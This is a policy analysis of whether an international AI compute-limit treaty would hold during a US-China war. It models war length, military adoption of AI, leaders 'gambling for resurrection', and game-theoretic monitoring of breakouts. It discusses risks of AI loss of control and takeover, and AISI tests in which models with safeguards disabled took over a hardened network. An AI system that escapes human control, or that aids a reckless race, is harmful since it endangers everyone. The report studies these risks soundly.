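The AI Futures Project's supplement on the decline of the deal gives about a 50 percent chance that a slowdown agreement breaks down or seriously degrades, from any cause, in its first ten years. Friedman reports the figure more exactly as 48 percent. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote Plan A, puts the risk over the first five years at 35 to 40 percent, with wide error bars. About half of that is the chance that the deal dissolves, and the rest is the chance that it survives but loses much of its effect.

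If the five-year and ten-year figures can be combined, they imply a risk of roughly 8 to 10 percent a year in the first five years and 3 to 4 percent a year in the next five, so the agreement would be most fragile when it was new. Lifland guesses that a complete halt would be more likely to fail than Plan A, because better AI could help the parties develop technologies that stabilise the deal. He isn't confident about this, since AI progress could also destabilise the deal.

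These are forecasters' judgments about a treaty that has never existed, and they don't separate war from other causes. The risk would presumably be much higher than the yearly average during a war between the United States and China, and lower in a quiet year.

Another of the plan's authors puts the chance that a covert project overtakes the agreement, or is on track to, at around 20 percent. He thinks that outcome would be about 1.3 times as bad as a breakdown of the agreement. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives 26 for a covert project and 50 for a breakdown, so he considers breakdown the bigger danger. The two figures can't simply be added, because the discovery of a covert project might itself end the agreement.

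Astral Codex Ten gives a reason for governments not to panic at the first report of hidden chips. The project expects about 1.5 percent of existing chips to escape tracing, and calculates that their owners would need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage. This assumes everyone else keeps to the plan, which a government at war might not believe.

### Pressure at home

Some people would want to lift the limit before any war began. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, partly because their leaders tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI and stand to gain personally from it. Investors in data centres have also assumed that models will keep improving. A war would let all of them present their interests as national defence.

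They could also draw on older suspicions. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American security think tank, argues that China gains by slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up. Friedman sees a similar problem in the terms of Plan A. Washington may resent a deal that gives Chinese companies time and algorithms to catch up, but Beijing would regard a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Either way, one of the two governments would probably enter a war feeling that the limit favoured the enemy.

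Public opinion might discourage a government from lifting the limit. According to Finke, surveys make public support for limiting AI look plausible in the United States and Britain, though there is little data for most countries. But people who favour a limit in peacetime might change their minds if an enemy seemed to be gaining from it.

Officials' fears may be a stronger restraint. Barnett argues that leaders worried enough to restrict their own developers would probably also be worried enough to enforce the rules abroad. War wouldn't remove the danger that made them accept a limit. Anyone who believes that a new AI system could defeat a great power also has reason to fear what it might do if nobody could control it. Ministers, generals and legislators might be almost as afraid that one of their colleagues would control it.

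The armed forces would also keep all the AI they already had, so anyone who wanted to lift the limit would have to argue that a better model would be ready in time to affect the war.

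## Would lifting help a state win the war it is in?

Suppose a state is at war and its enemy will keep to the compute limit whatever happens. Lifting its own limit might give the state a stronger AI model in time to avoid defeat. It would also increase the risk of loss of control, in which AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer stop or correct them.

A simple calculation can compare the two. The expected gain is the chance that the war is still going when the new AI is usable, times the reduction in the chance of defeat, times the cost of defeat. The expected loss is the added risk of loss of control, times everything the state values. With the cost of defeat written as a fraction of everything the state values, lifting pays only if:

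chance that the war continues × reduction in the chance of defeat × cost of defeat > added risk of loss of control

For example, suppose the new AI takes nine months to become usable. Wars last 15 months on average, and a war is equally likely to end in any month, however long it has gone on (an exponential distribution). The chance that the war is still going after nine months is e^(−9/15), or 55 percent. If the AI would cut the chance of defeat by 30 percentage points, and defeat would cost the state 40 percent of what it values, the expected gain is 0.55 × 0.30 × 0.40, or about 7 percent of what the state values. The state should lift the limit only if doing so raises the risk of catastrophe by less than about 7 percentage points. If defeat would cost the state everything, the threshold is about 16 percentage points.

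Defeat is much worse in some wars than in others. The United States would still exist after losing a war over Taiwan, so even 40 percent looks high for that case. At 10 percent, the threshold would be below 2 percent.

### How long do wars last?

The assumed average of 15 months is roughly right, but most wars are much shorter. freerangestats.info's *Durations of wars* (2026) uses the Correlates of War database, which covers wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. The mean length is 408 days, or about 13 months, but a few very long wars raise it, and the median is 139 days. About a third of the wars lasted more than 261 days. A state that lifted the limit on the first day of a war would have about a one-in-three chance of still being at war nine months later, well below the 55 percent in the example. That lowers the acceptable risk to about 4 percent if defeat means losing 40 percent,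 and to 10 percent if it means losing everything.

A government would probably wait before lifting the limit, and many short wars would be over by then. *Durations of wars*, whose author says he is no military historian, reports that wars that reach 74 days have a median total length of 261 days, and that one in ten lasts more than 1,752 days. It uses 74 days because the war between the United States, Israel and Iran had lasted that long in May 2026. Interpolating between these figures gives a war of that age roughly a 45 percent chance of continuing for another nine months. The acceptable risk from lifting the limit is then about 5 percent, or 13 percent if defeat means losing everything.

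In these data, a war that has already lasted some time can be expected to continue for longer than one that has just begun. The median time remaining is 139 days at the start of a war and 187 days once it has lasted 74 days. But a study of 78 wars by Bennett and Stam, described in *Predictions of War Duration* (2025), found that a war's age made no difference to how much longer it would last. Both results could be true. If some wars are short by nature and others long, the short ones end early and the wars still going are mostly long ones, even though no single war becomes harder to end. Bennett and Stam controlled for such differences, using up to 17 variables.

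Their best model was still wrong by a factor of 3.3 on average. A government that expects a 15-month war should therefore prepare for one that lasts five months or four years. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, doubted that the war in Iraq would last six months, but it lasted eight years. A government that underestimates a war's length in this way would see no point in lifting the limit at first, and might later regret keeping it.

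*Predictions of War Duration* also analyses a longer list of wars, from 1480 to 1941. It gives a half-life of 1.25 years, which isn't the median length. In the fitted curve, the mean length is 3.6 years and more than 80 percent of wars last over a year. If modern wars followed that curve, the acceptable risk in the example would be about 10 percent. The two lists presumably differ in what they count as a war. The list of wars between states seems the better guide here, although it contains no war between two nuclear-armed great powers.

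### How long do armed forces take to use a new model?

Training a new model from scratch would probably take three to ten months, and the armed forces would then need time to put it to use. *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), proposes that governments measure part of this delay. It defines "compute mobilization latency" as the time between a decision to use computing for a national purpose and when the capacity is running.

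The United States offers some evidence about the later part. Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in the government's top-secret cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). The Department of War's AI strategy (2026) requires officials to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release.

In practice, the department has been slower than that. Konkel and Kelley (2026), in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*, reported in June that ChatGPT would soon join the department's AI platform. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reported that it arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing, and only for unclassified work. The agreement to provide ChatGPT dated from 2025.

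Even when military staff have an AI model, they may not use it for much that affects a war. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* reports that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil within nine months of its launch. The department intends ChatGPT on the platform mainly for paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that early in 2026 some service members doubted the platform could do more than basic office tasks. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the armed forces depends mainly on how well they absorb it, and suggested that they have plenty available but are badly placed to use it.

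War would probably speed up the adoption of new models. Officials could waive security tests, and a few hundred cyber specialists can learn to use a model much faster than three million employees. The Pentagon already has agreements to put leading AI systems on classified networks, according to Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*. In September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Once a system can take models from several suppliers, replacing one model with another should be fairly quick.

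A finished model would probably take a few months to have a serious effect on cyber operations or planning. New weapons or a new way of fighting would take much longer. The table shows how the total delay changes the result for a state that lifts the limit when the war begins, if the AI again cuts the chance of defeat by 30 percentage points. Some of the war-length figures are interpolated.

| Delay until the new AI is usable | Chance that the war is still going | Acceptable added risk if defeat costs 40% | Acceptable added risk if defeat costs everything |
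|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 61% | 7% | 18% |
| 9 months | 33% | 4% | 10% |
| 18 months | 24% | 3% | 7% |
| 27 months | 19% | 2% | 6% |

A state would probably have to train an existing model further, rather than build a new one, to meet the three-month deadline. That might add less risk, but it would be less likely to cut the chance of defeat by as much as 30 percentage points.

### What do existing models already provide?

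The calculation should count only what the new AI would add to the models a state can already run under the limit. Those models can do a lot, at least in cyber operations. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

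Human experts had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. The models had to recover the stored form of an administrator's password, with no instructions on how to do it. They tested hypotheses, built their own tools and devised new techniques. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, a million dollars would pay for about 6,000 attempts.

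The test was easier than a wartime attack in several ways. Automated protection was running on the computers, but no human or AI defenders responded to the intrusion. One of the main protections in Windows was turned off, and a configuration error let the models reach internal systems from the start. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most organisations' networks. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards against misuse, but this matters less because a government at war could presumably get versions without them.

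Results on real software and hardware are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 percent of hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none at the highest level of difficulty.

A state could also get more out of these models without training new ones. AISI notes that better supporting software, larger budgets or a human guiding the model could improve the results. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, the chief AI officer at US Cyber Command, told Axios that the command's operators are "very well set for what they need right now."

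The same tests also give a reason to want the next model. The success rate on Zero Energy rose from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100 percent with the Astra models. A government could reasonably hope for another such jump, perhaps against networks with active defenders. The enemy might also soon have tools as good as today's. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* reports that AISI thinks comparable abilities may appear in 2027 in models with published weights. If both sides had such models, neither would gain much of an advantage from them, but a state could gain one from a new model that its enemy lacked.

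### Would stronger AI be decisive?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has made probably the best-known case that lifting limits would help. He predicted in 2024 that superintelligence will give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). The argument is that AI could do most or all human work, including research. Large numbers of AI systems could then speed up technology and production so much that the leading state's armed forces would overwhelm everyone else's. If AI also improved itself rapidly, even a small lead might become a very large one.

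To be decisive against a nuclear power, AI would also have to weaken that power's ability to retaliate. Pruet and colleagues describe one way this might happen. Submarines carrying nuclear missiles are safe because they are hard to find. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, the field would make a century's progress by 2040, and navies might be able to find the submarines.

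Pruet and colleagues also describe a quicker route, through better planning. In many military operations, a move can look attractive and turn out badly only several decisions later. For example, an army might reorganise its supply lines and find out too late that the enemy had wanted it to. A side that can plan further ahead than its enemy can set traps that the enemy can't see. The advantage could appear suddenly, once one side can plan far enough ahead for the usual traps and the other can't. They present both examples as possibilities, and say that nobody they interviewed was confident they could predict how AI will affect security.

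Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive. AI far more advanced than the enemy's might win a war, but a slight lead might not, and a large enough lead may be hard to gain. They cite Ding and Dafoe's view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. Progress in robotics is comparatively slow, so even very capable AI might not manufacture these weapons fast enough.

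The enemy could also steal the model or attack the data centre. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where level five can stop a determined effort by a powerful state. Reaching level four or five would take more than a few months of quick fixes.

Some of these objections are weaker if the enemy keeps to the limit. Its models would improve slowly, if at all, while the state that lifted its limit could build one generation after another. But that state might have time for only one or two generations during the present war. Theft would remain a serious problem, because the enemy could use a stolen model without exceeding its own training limit. Fear of starting a war might deter a rival from bombing a data centre in peacetime, but an enemy already at war has much less reason to hold back.

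The timing also makes some kinds of advantage much more plausible than others. If the new AI arrived nine months into a 15-month war and made research ten times faster, the remaining six months would yield five years' worth of progress on finding submarines, but the navy would still have to build the sensors and put them in the sea. Better cyberattacks and plans don't need new factories and could tip a close war, but cutting the chance of defeat by 30 percentage points seems optimistic for the first new model.

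The enemy might also react before the AI was ready. Katzke and Futerman argue that a nuclear power could see a rival's superintelligence project as a threat to its existence and risk a limited attack to stop it. A state that lifted the limit to avoid defeat might therefore provoke its enemy to escalate months before the new AI could help, a risk the simple calculation leaves out.

### Does a bigger advantage mean a bigger risk?

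Katzke and Futerman mainly argue that AI powerful enough to be worth racing for would also endanger its makers. They think loss of control would be more harmful, and also more likely because a decisive lead probably requires very fast progress. Methods that control one model may fail on a much more capable one, and researchers would have little time to find new methods. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is overall.

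In the calculation, the reduction in the chance of defeat and the added risk therefore tend to rise together. Suppose that the chance that the war continues is one in three and that the state would lose 40 percent of what it values if defeated. AI that cuts the chance of defeat by 5 points would justify an added risk of only 0.7 percent. AI that cuts it by 60 points would justify 8 percent, but it would also be much closer to superintelligence. In one example, Katzke and Futerman assume a 10 percent chance that developing superintelligence leads to loss of control. At that level of risk, the state should keep the limit unless it would lose at least about half of what it values if defeated.

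Haste would increase the risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI advances twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to work with each model before a stronger one replaces it. Much safety research also consists of tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour. These are of little use unless somebody can halt the project when a model fails, and a government losing a war might ignore a bad result.

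Advocates of racing argue that more capable models help safety research, because researchers can study them and use them as assistants. That might be true over several years, but a laboratory with nine months to help win a war would probably use most of its computing power for the war.

Defence officials may also rate the risk as low. The Department of War's strategy tells them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The instruction is about adopting AI in general and doesn't mention lifting a limit, but the same officials would probably advise the government on that decision.

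### Who gains from lifting: the state, its leader or humanity?

A decision that is rational for a state may be bad for humanity. One side's defeat is partly the other side's gain, while loss of control would harm everyone, including countries that stayed out of the war. If humanity would lose only 2 percent of what it values from the state's defeat, lifting the limits would be justified only if the added risk of loss of control were below about 0.2 percent.

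Katzke and Futerman recount that the physicist Arthur Compton applied this view to an extreme case, the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the end of mankind. A state concerned only with its own survival would consider the two outcomes equally bad.

Humanity could have more at stake than this, depending on who would win. If the victor would impose a lasting dictatorship on much of the world, humanity might lose 20 percent in a defeat, and the acceptable risk would rise to 2 percent. But victory might not protect freedom. Katzke and Futerman warn that the few people controlling a superintelligence would also have a decisive advantage over their own country, making a coup far more likely.

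A leader's private interests can also favor risks that are bad for the state. A defeated leader may lose office, freedom or life, even if the country recovers within a few years. A leader who expects to fall anyway takes a risk that is bad for the country, because success would save the leader and a worse defeat would change little for the leader. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. George Downs and David Rocke applied the idea to war in 1994. In *War and Punishment* (2000), Hein Goemans argued that the temptation is strongest in regimes that are neither democratic nor fully repressive. Their leaders can expect severe punishment even after a moderate defeat, whereas democratic leaders usually lose only their office and dictators can often suppress their opponents.

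The simple rule used so far understates this temptation, because loss of control does no further harm to a leader whom defeat would have destroyed anyway. Suppose a leader has only a 10 percent chance of winning the war, would not survive defeat, and cares about nothing but survival. If new AI has a one-in-three chance of arriving in time, and would add 30 percentage points to the chance of winning if it did, it would raise the leader's chance of survival to 20 percent, leaving aside loss of control. The leader would accept up to a 50 percent risk of loss of control, because a risk that high would only bring the chance of survival back to 10 percent.

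The next table applies the same correction to the state and to humanity. The correction makes much less difference to them because both would keep most of what they value if the state lost.

| Whose interests count | Cost of defeat | Acceptable added risk if defeat is 50% likely | Acceptable added risk if defeat is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state | 40% | 5% | 6% |
| A leader who would not survive defeat | 100% | 17% | 50% |
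| Humanity | 2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Few leaders are that selfish, and most would survive a defeat. But a leader's interests differ most from the state's when the war is going badly, which is also when the leader is most likely to consider lifting the limit. The leader would still need engineers, officials and perhaps legislators to cooperate, and most of them would expect to survive a defeat.

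## Would lifting be rational if a rival might lift first?

The calculation for a single state assumed that its enemy would keep to the limit whatever happened. In practice, the enemy faces the same decision, and each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such decisions, has two standard descriptions of this situation, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

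### A prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other side does, although both would be better off if both kept it than if both broke it. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will help, but a hunter who expects to be abandoned should go after rabbits.

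In a prisoner's dilemma, a government would lift the limit even if it were certain that its rival would comply, whereas in a stag hunt it would do so only if it doubted that its rival would comply.

Which game two states are in depends largely on how they rate the danger of AI. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a simple rule. It gives a mutual pause a value of zero. A state that builds superintelligence while its rival pauses either wins or loses control, and loss of control is equally bad for both. Building it pays only if:

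risk of loss of control < 1 ÷ (1 + harm from loss of control ÷ benefit of winning)

The threshold is 50 percent if loss of control is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The states are in a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a stag hunt above it. The formula leaves out the harm from losing the race because it describes what a state should do when its rival pauses.

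Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar result for AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. In their model, a country that accelerates is more likely to get there first, but its haste harms both countries. If, for example, accelerating raises its chance from 50 to 80 percent, its expected gain is 30 percent of the difference in value between coming first and coming second. If the harm is smaller than that gain, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is larger, both can stay at the slower pace, as long as each trusts the other to do so.

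In every version of the model that Abraham and colleagues analyse, a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will. This follows partly from the assumption that one hasty country is enough to create the full shared danger, so a second adds none. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second racer might add to the risk, which would change the game's payoffs. A government whose rival has already lifted the limit therefore needs to know whether joining in would make a catastrophe more likely.

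### How sure must a government be?

A government in a stag hunt could prefer that both sides keep the limit and still lift it first because it fears its rival will do so. The payoffs in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* can be used to calculate how confident a government would have to be in its rival before keeping the limit made sense, although the post doesn't do this calculation. The next table assumes that loss of control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and that each side has an even chance of winning if both build.

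| Risk of loss of control | Confidence needed if losing is as bad as winning is good | Confidence needed if losing is five times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 81% | 93% |
| 15% | 63% | 84% |
| 20% | 44% | 71% |
| 30% | 26% | 51% |

At a 20 percent risk, a government should keep the limit if it thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to do the same. If losing would be five times as bad, as it might be in a war for survival, the threshold rises to 71 percent. War therefore increases the confidence a government needs while removing the inspectors and diplomats who provided it.

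Fear of a rival can be enough to make a state go first. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States sees a 10 percent risk of losing control if it goes ahead, and a 20 percent chance that, if it holds back, China will develop superintelligence and either lose control or gain a decisive military advantage. If the United States considers these outcomes equally bad, it goes ahead. But the 20 percent depends partly on what China expects the United States to do. If an agreement brought the figure below 10 percent, the same reasoning would favour restraint. Katzke and Futerman think the race is a stag hunt, and that one state could secure the other's cooperation by credibly promising to cooperate if the other does.

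War could undermine such promises. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a game in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although both economies would grow more if they cooperated. Adding powerful new weapons or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike to this game makes the competition worse. Shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control, could make cooperation possible again.

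The temptation to lift the limit first also depends on the size of the head start. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes judging agreements by how much they would increase the first defector's chance of winning. If both sides could restart quickly, the first to lift the limit would gain little, and neither would need to lift it on a rumour that the other was about to.

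### Gan's model of a monitored pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop developing more capable AI but continue safety research. Either can break out by secretly resuming development. Each country's payoff depends on the risk of catastrophe, what it has if it survives, and what it loses through its choice. In the paper's main example, survival is worth 1 and full strategic control is worth another 4. The countries share control equally unless one breaks out and the other doesn't respond.

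| What happens | Risk of catastrophe | Value if the country survives | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| The country breaks out and its rival doesn't respond | 20% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| The country waits while its rival advances | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Each payoff is the chance of survival times the value, minus the cost. For example, a mutual pause gives 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Breaking out yields more than pausing whether the rival pauses (3.2 rather than 2.5) or advances (1.0 rather than 0.6).

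A country that discovers a breakout can restart its own development and recover half of strategic control, a share worth 2. It has a 60 percent chance of surviving, so the expected benefit is 1.2. Against that, it loses 0.6 to the extra development and 0.2 because the risk of catastrophe rises by 20 percentage points, which endangers the basic value of survival. The benefit exceeds the total loss of 0.8, so restarting is rational, and the rival should expect it.

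Under these payoffs, a government has strong reason not to lift the limit openly as a precaution. Its rival would see this and restart, and both would get 1.0 instead of 2.5. Even if the government assumes it would always discover a rival's breakout too late, waiting is better on average unless the breakout is more than about 79 percent likely. The temptation in this model comes from the chance to advance in secret.

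Monitoring reduces that temptation. A country that breaks out gets a payoff of 3.2 if nobody discovers it in time and 1.0 if somebody does. If the chance of timely discovery is 32 percent, the average payoff falls to 2.5, the same as from complying. Gan assumes that proof of a breakout turns up at random, at an average of *m* findings a month, and that the other country can use a finding only within a response window of *w* months. The chance of timely discovery is then 1 − e^(−*mw*). For that chance to reach 32 percent with a 12-month window, *m* has to be at least 0.032, or about one finding every 31 months.

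That much monitoring is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. To keep its chance of success below 10 percent, monitoring would have to be six times as intensive, which neither country would accept. In the example, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 times *m*, and the payoff from cooperation is only 1.5 higher than from racing, so the most they would accept is about 0.056 findings a month.

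At the minimum level of monitoring, 0.032 findings a month, complying is exactly as good as cheating if the rival is certain to comply, so any doubt about the rival makes cheating the better choice. According to the same formulas, raising monitoring to 0.04 would let a government tolerate up to a 36 percent chance that its rival was already cheating, and the highest level the countries would pay for would raise that to 64 percent. An agreement meant to survive a war scare would therefore need more than the minimum monitoring in place before the scare began.

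### Why the agreement weakens with time

The response window depends on the catch-up time, which is how long the follower needs to match the capability of a leader that stays paused. It starts at 12 months, twice the follower's lag, because the follower's progress slows as the gap closes and there is less left to learn from the leader. In Gan's calibration, learning from the leader accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

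During the pause, neither country's AI improves, but both keep adding chips. A secret programme that begins later starts with more computing power and closes the same gap sooner. The other country then has less time to notice, so deterrence requires more monitoring, which reduces the gain from cooperating.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Findings a month needed to deter | Payoff from cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
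|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Both countries would rather race openly once the payoff from cooperating falls below 1.0. That happens after month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last until month 31.8. By then, too little of a 36-month pause would remain for a secret programme to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement couldn't begin.

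Cooperation also ends sooner if the leader responds slowly. If the leader needs a month to restart, cooperation lasts until month 14.8, and if it needs two, until month 10.9. Preparing a large training run after a long pause might take three months, in which case cooperation would end around month 7. Plan A's second pause, by contrast, is meant to last five years. Gan finds that the countries could extend cooperation to month 25.5 by committing the follower to as much safety research as the leader and verifying it.

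How quickly this happens depends heavily on how fast computing power grows. Gan assumes it will double every six months. If it doubled every three months, cooperation would end at month 10.9. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.6-fold growth a year means doubling about every nine months, so the agreement would last longer. A war might slow the process further if it stopped chip production in Taiwan.

### What war would change

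Gan doesn't analyse war, so the wartime assumptions in these calculations are this report's own. The calculations use his formulas to show which changes matter, not to predict what governments would do.

Suppose first that inspectors leave and monitoring falls from 0.032 to 0.02 findings a month. With a 12-month window, the chance of discovering a breakout in time drops from 32 to 21 percent. A secret advance then has an average payoff of 2.73 (0.79 × 3.2 + 0.21 × 1.0), compared with 2.5 for complying, so it becomes the better choice even if neither government has become more aggressive or more afraid. At that rate of monitoring, deterrence would need a window of about 19 months, which is longer than the window the pause provides even at the start.

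Wartime haste could also make a race more dangerous. If the risk of catastrophe in a contested race rose above about 53 percent, with everything else unchanged, a government that discovered a breakout would do better to keep waiting. At 60 percent, joining the race would be worth 0.4 and waiting would still be worth 0.6.

That would be a good reason not to lift the limit in response, but it would also remove the threat that had protected the agreement. A rival that knew this would expect to get 3.2 from breaking out whether or not anybody noticed, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. The two countries would be playing chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Each government would try to convince the other that it would race regardless of the danger.

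A desperate leader might find that easy. If a leader cared only about strategic control and saw no separate value in survival, restarting would be worthwhile until the risk reached 70 percent. The leader described earlier, who would not survive defeat, therefore endangers the agreement but might also be better at deterring others from breaking it.

If war doubled the value of strategic control from 4 to 8, cooperation would last only until about month 11, even with peacetime monitoring. But a country that broke out alone might also be reckless. If an unanswered breakout carried more than a 34 percent risk of catastrophe, the country would do better by complying, even if nobody ever discovered the breakout. The prisoner's dilemma would then become a stag hunt, and reassurance would matter more than punishment.

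Gan's alternative scenario shows that the credibility of the threat to restart depends on how dangerous a race would be. It uses the AI Futures Project's figures, which imply an 80 percent risk of catastrophe if the countries race from the start of the pause. Restarting isn't worthwhile at first, so the threat isn't credible until 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less deadly. Cooperation is then possible only until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, in which a race carries a 28 percent risk, the threat is credible from the beginning, but the countries gain so little from avoiding a race that they would stop paying for monitoring after about three days.

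### Does overtaking mean winning?

These results all assume that overtaking a paused leader is a decisive success for the follower. In Gan's calibration, overtaking isn't decisive if what counts is being first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A follower that broke out on the first day and met no response would overtake the leader after 12 months. But once ahead, it would have nobody to learn from and would have to rely on its own research, which runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace. The leader would restart after 36 months, as planned, and still reach that level first, in month 39.6.

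A breakout by the follower is therefore worth 3.2 only if the follower can use its temporary lead before the leader recovers. That seems doubtful in peacetime but more plausible in a war, when a few months of superiority in cyberattacks might be enough to win a campaign or force a settlement.

The payoffs are assumptions, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The model also covers a single round of decisions, with no false alarms and no chance to stop a programme once it has begun. Repeated dealings might make cooperation easier, while false alarms would probably make it harder, especially in wartime. The exact months shouldn't be taken as forecasts, but the basic argument requires only that computing power grows during the pause and that a shorter response window makes cheating more attractive.

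Enough monitoring makes cooperation possible, but it can't guarantee that frightened governments will choose it. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because a government convinced that its rival will race does best by racing too.

### When the rivals are nearly equal

Gan's follower is weak. Its research strength is what 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would provide, and it otherwise relies on borrowed ideas. A follower also six months behind, but with as much computing power as the leader and no borrowed ideas, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for at the baseline cost.

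If the countries were equal in capability too, either would be ahead as soon as it broke out. The outcome would then depend on how long a lead it needs for a decisive advantage. If six months is enough, the agreement can't begin, but if it takes 12, cooperation lasts until month 12.4. Finke's estimate that American models are about seven months ahead resembles Gan's main example. But China's domestic research is surely stronger than that of Gan's follower, so the less favourable cases are probably closer to reality.

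*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also finds that rivals are most likely to race when neither is far ahead. The paper assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and calculates how bad a catastrophe must be, compared with the benefit of a safe win, before each side prefers to pause. In the model, a country that pauses can still win later.

For two equal states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas imply that both race if catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause, as in a stag hunt. Above 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races. The lower threshold falls to 0.8 if the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of winning, for example by sharing in the economic benefits. War would probably raise that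 threshold, since neither side would expect much generosity from the winner.

A larger gap creates a different problem. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice. The leader would pause, even if the follower raced, once catastrophe was about 1.4 times as bad as winning was good. The follower wouldn't pause until catastrophe was 3.6 times as bad, because cutting corners is its best chance of winning. Between those two values, the follower races while the leader stays paused, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. The state that is behind may therefore be the most likely to lift the limit first.

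A rival's hostility probably matters too. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. War turns moderately hostile rivals into bitter enemies, and a bitter enemy that is also capable might use the technology before catching up.

### Does it help to know more about the rival?

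*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI, where each team can improve its chances by skimping on safety. In the model, the danger increases with more teams, more hostility between them, and more information about how capable the teams are. A team that knows its rival is just behind has a strong reason to cut corners, so better information could make a panic more likely.

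Their result assumes that the team with the best performance always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let luck affect who wins. They compare races in which states know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's. A race is never more dangerous when states know nobody's capability than when they know only their own, because a state that can't tell whether it is ahead can't tell whether cutting corners would help.

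Whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities as well as their own depends on how much a small lead matters. With open information, states that learn they are far apart behave more safely, because the weaker one gives up and the stronger one can be careful, but states that learn they are close sprint. If a small lead is nearly certain to win, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the sprints do more harm than the added caution prevents. Openness is safer when luck matters more. In an illustration with very hostile states whose capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, openness is safer if a lead of 0.1 in performance gives less than about a 65 percent chance of winning.

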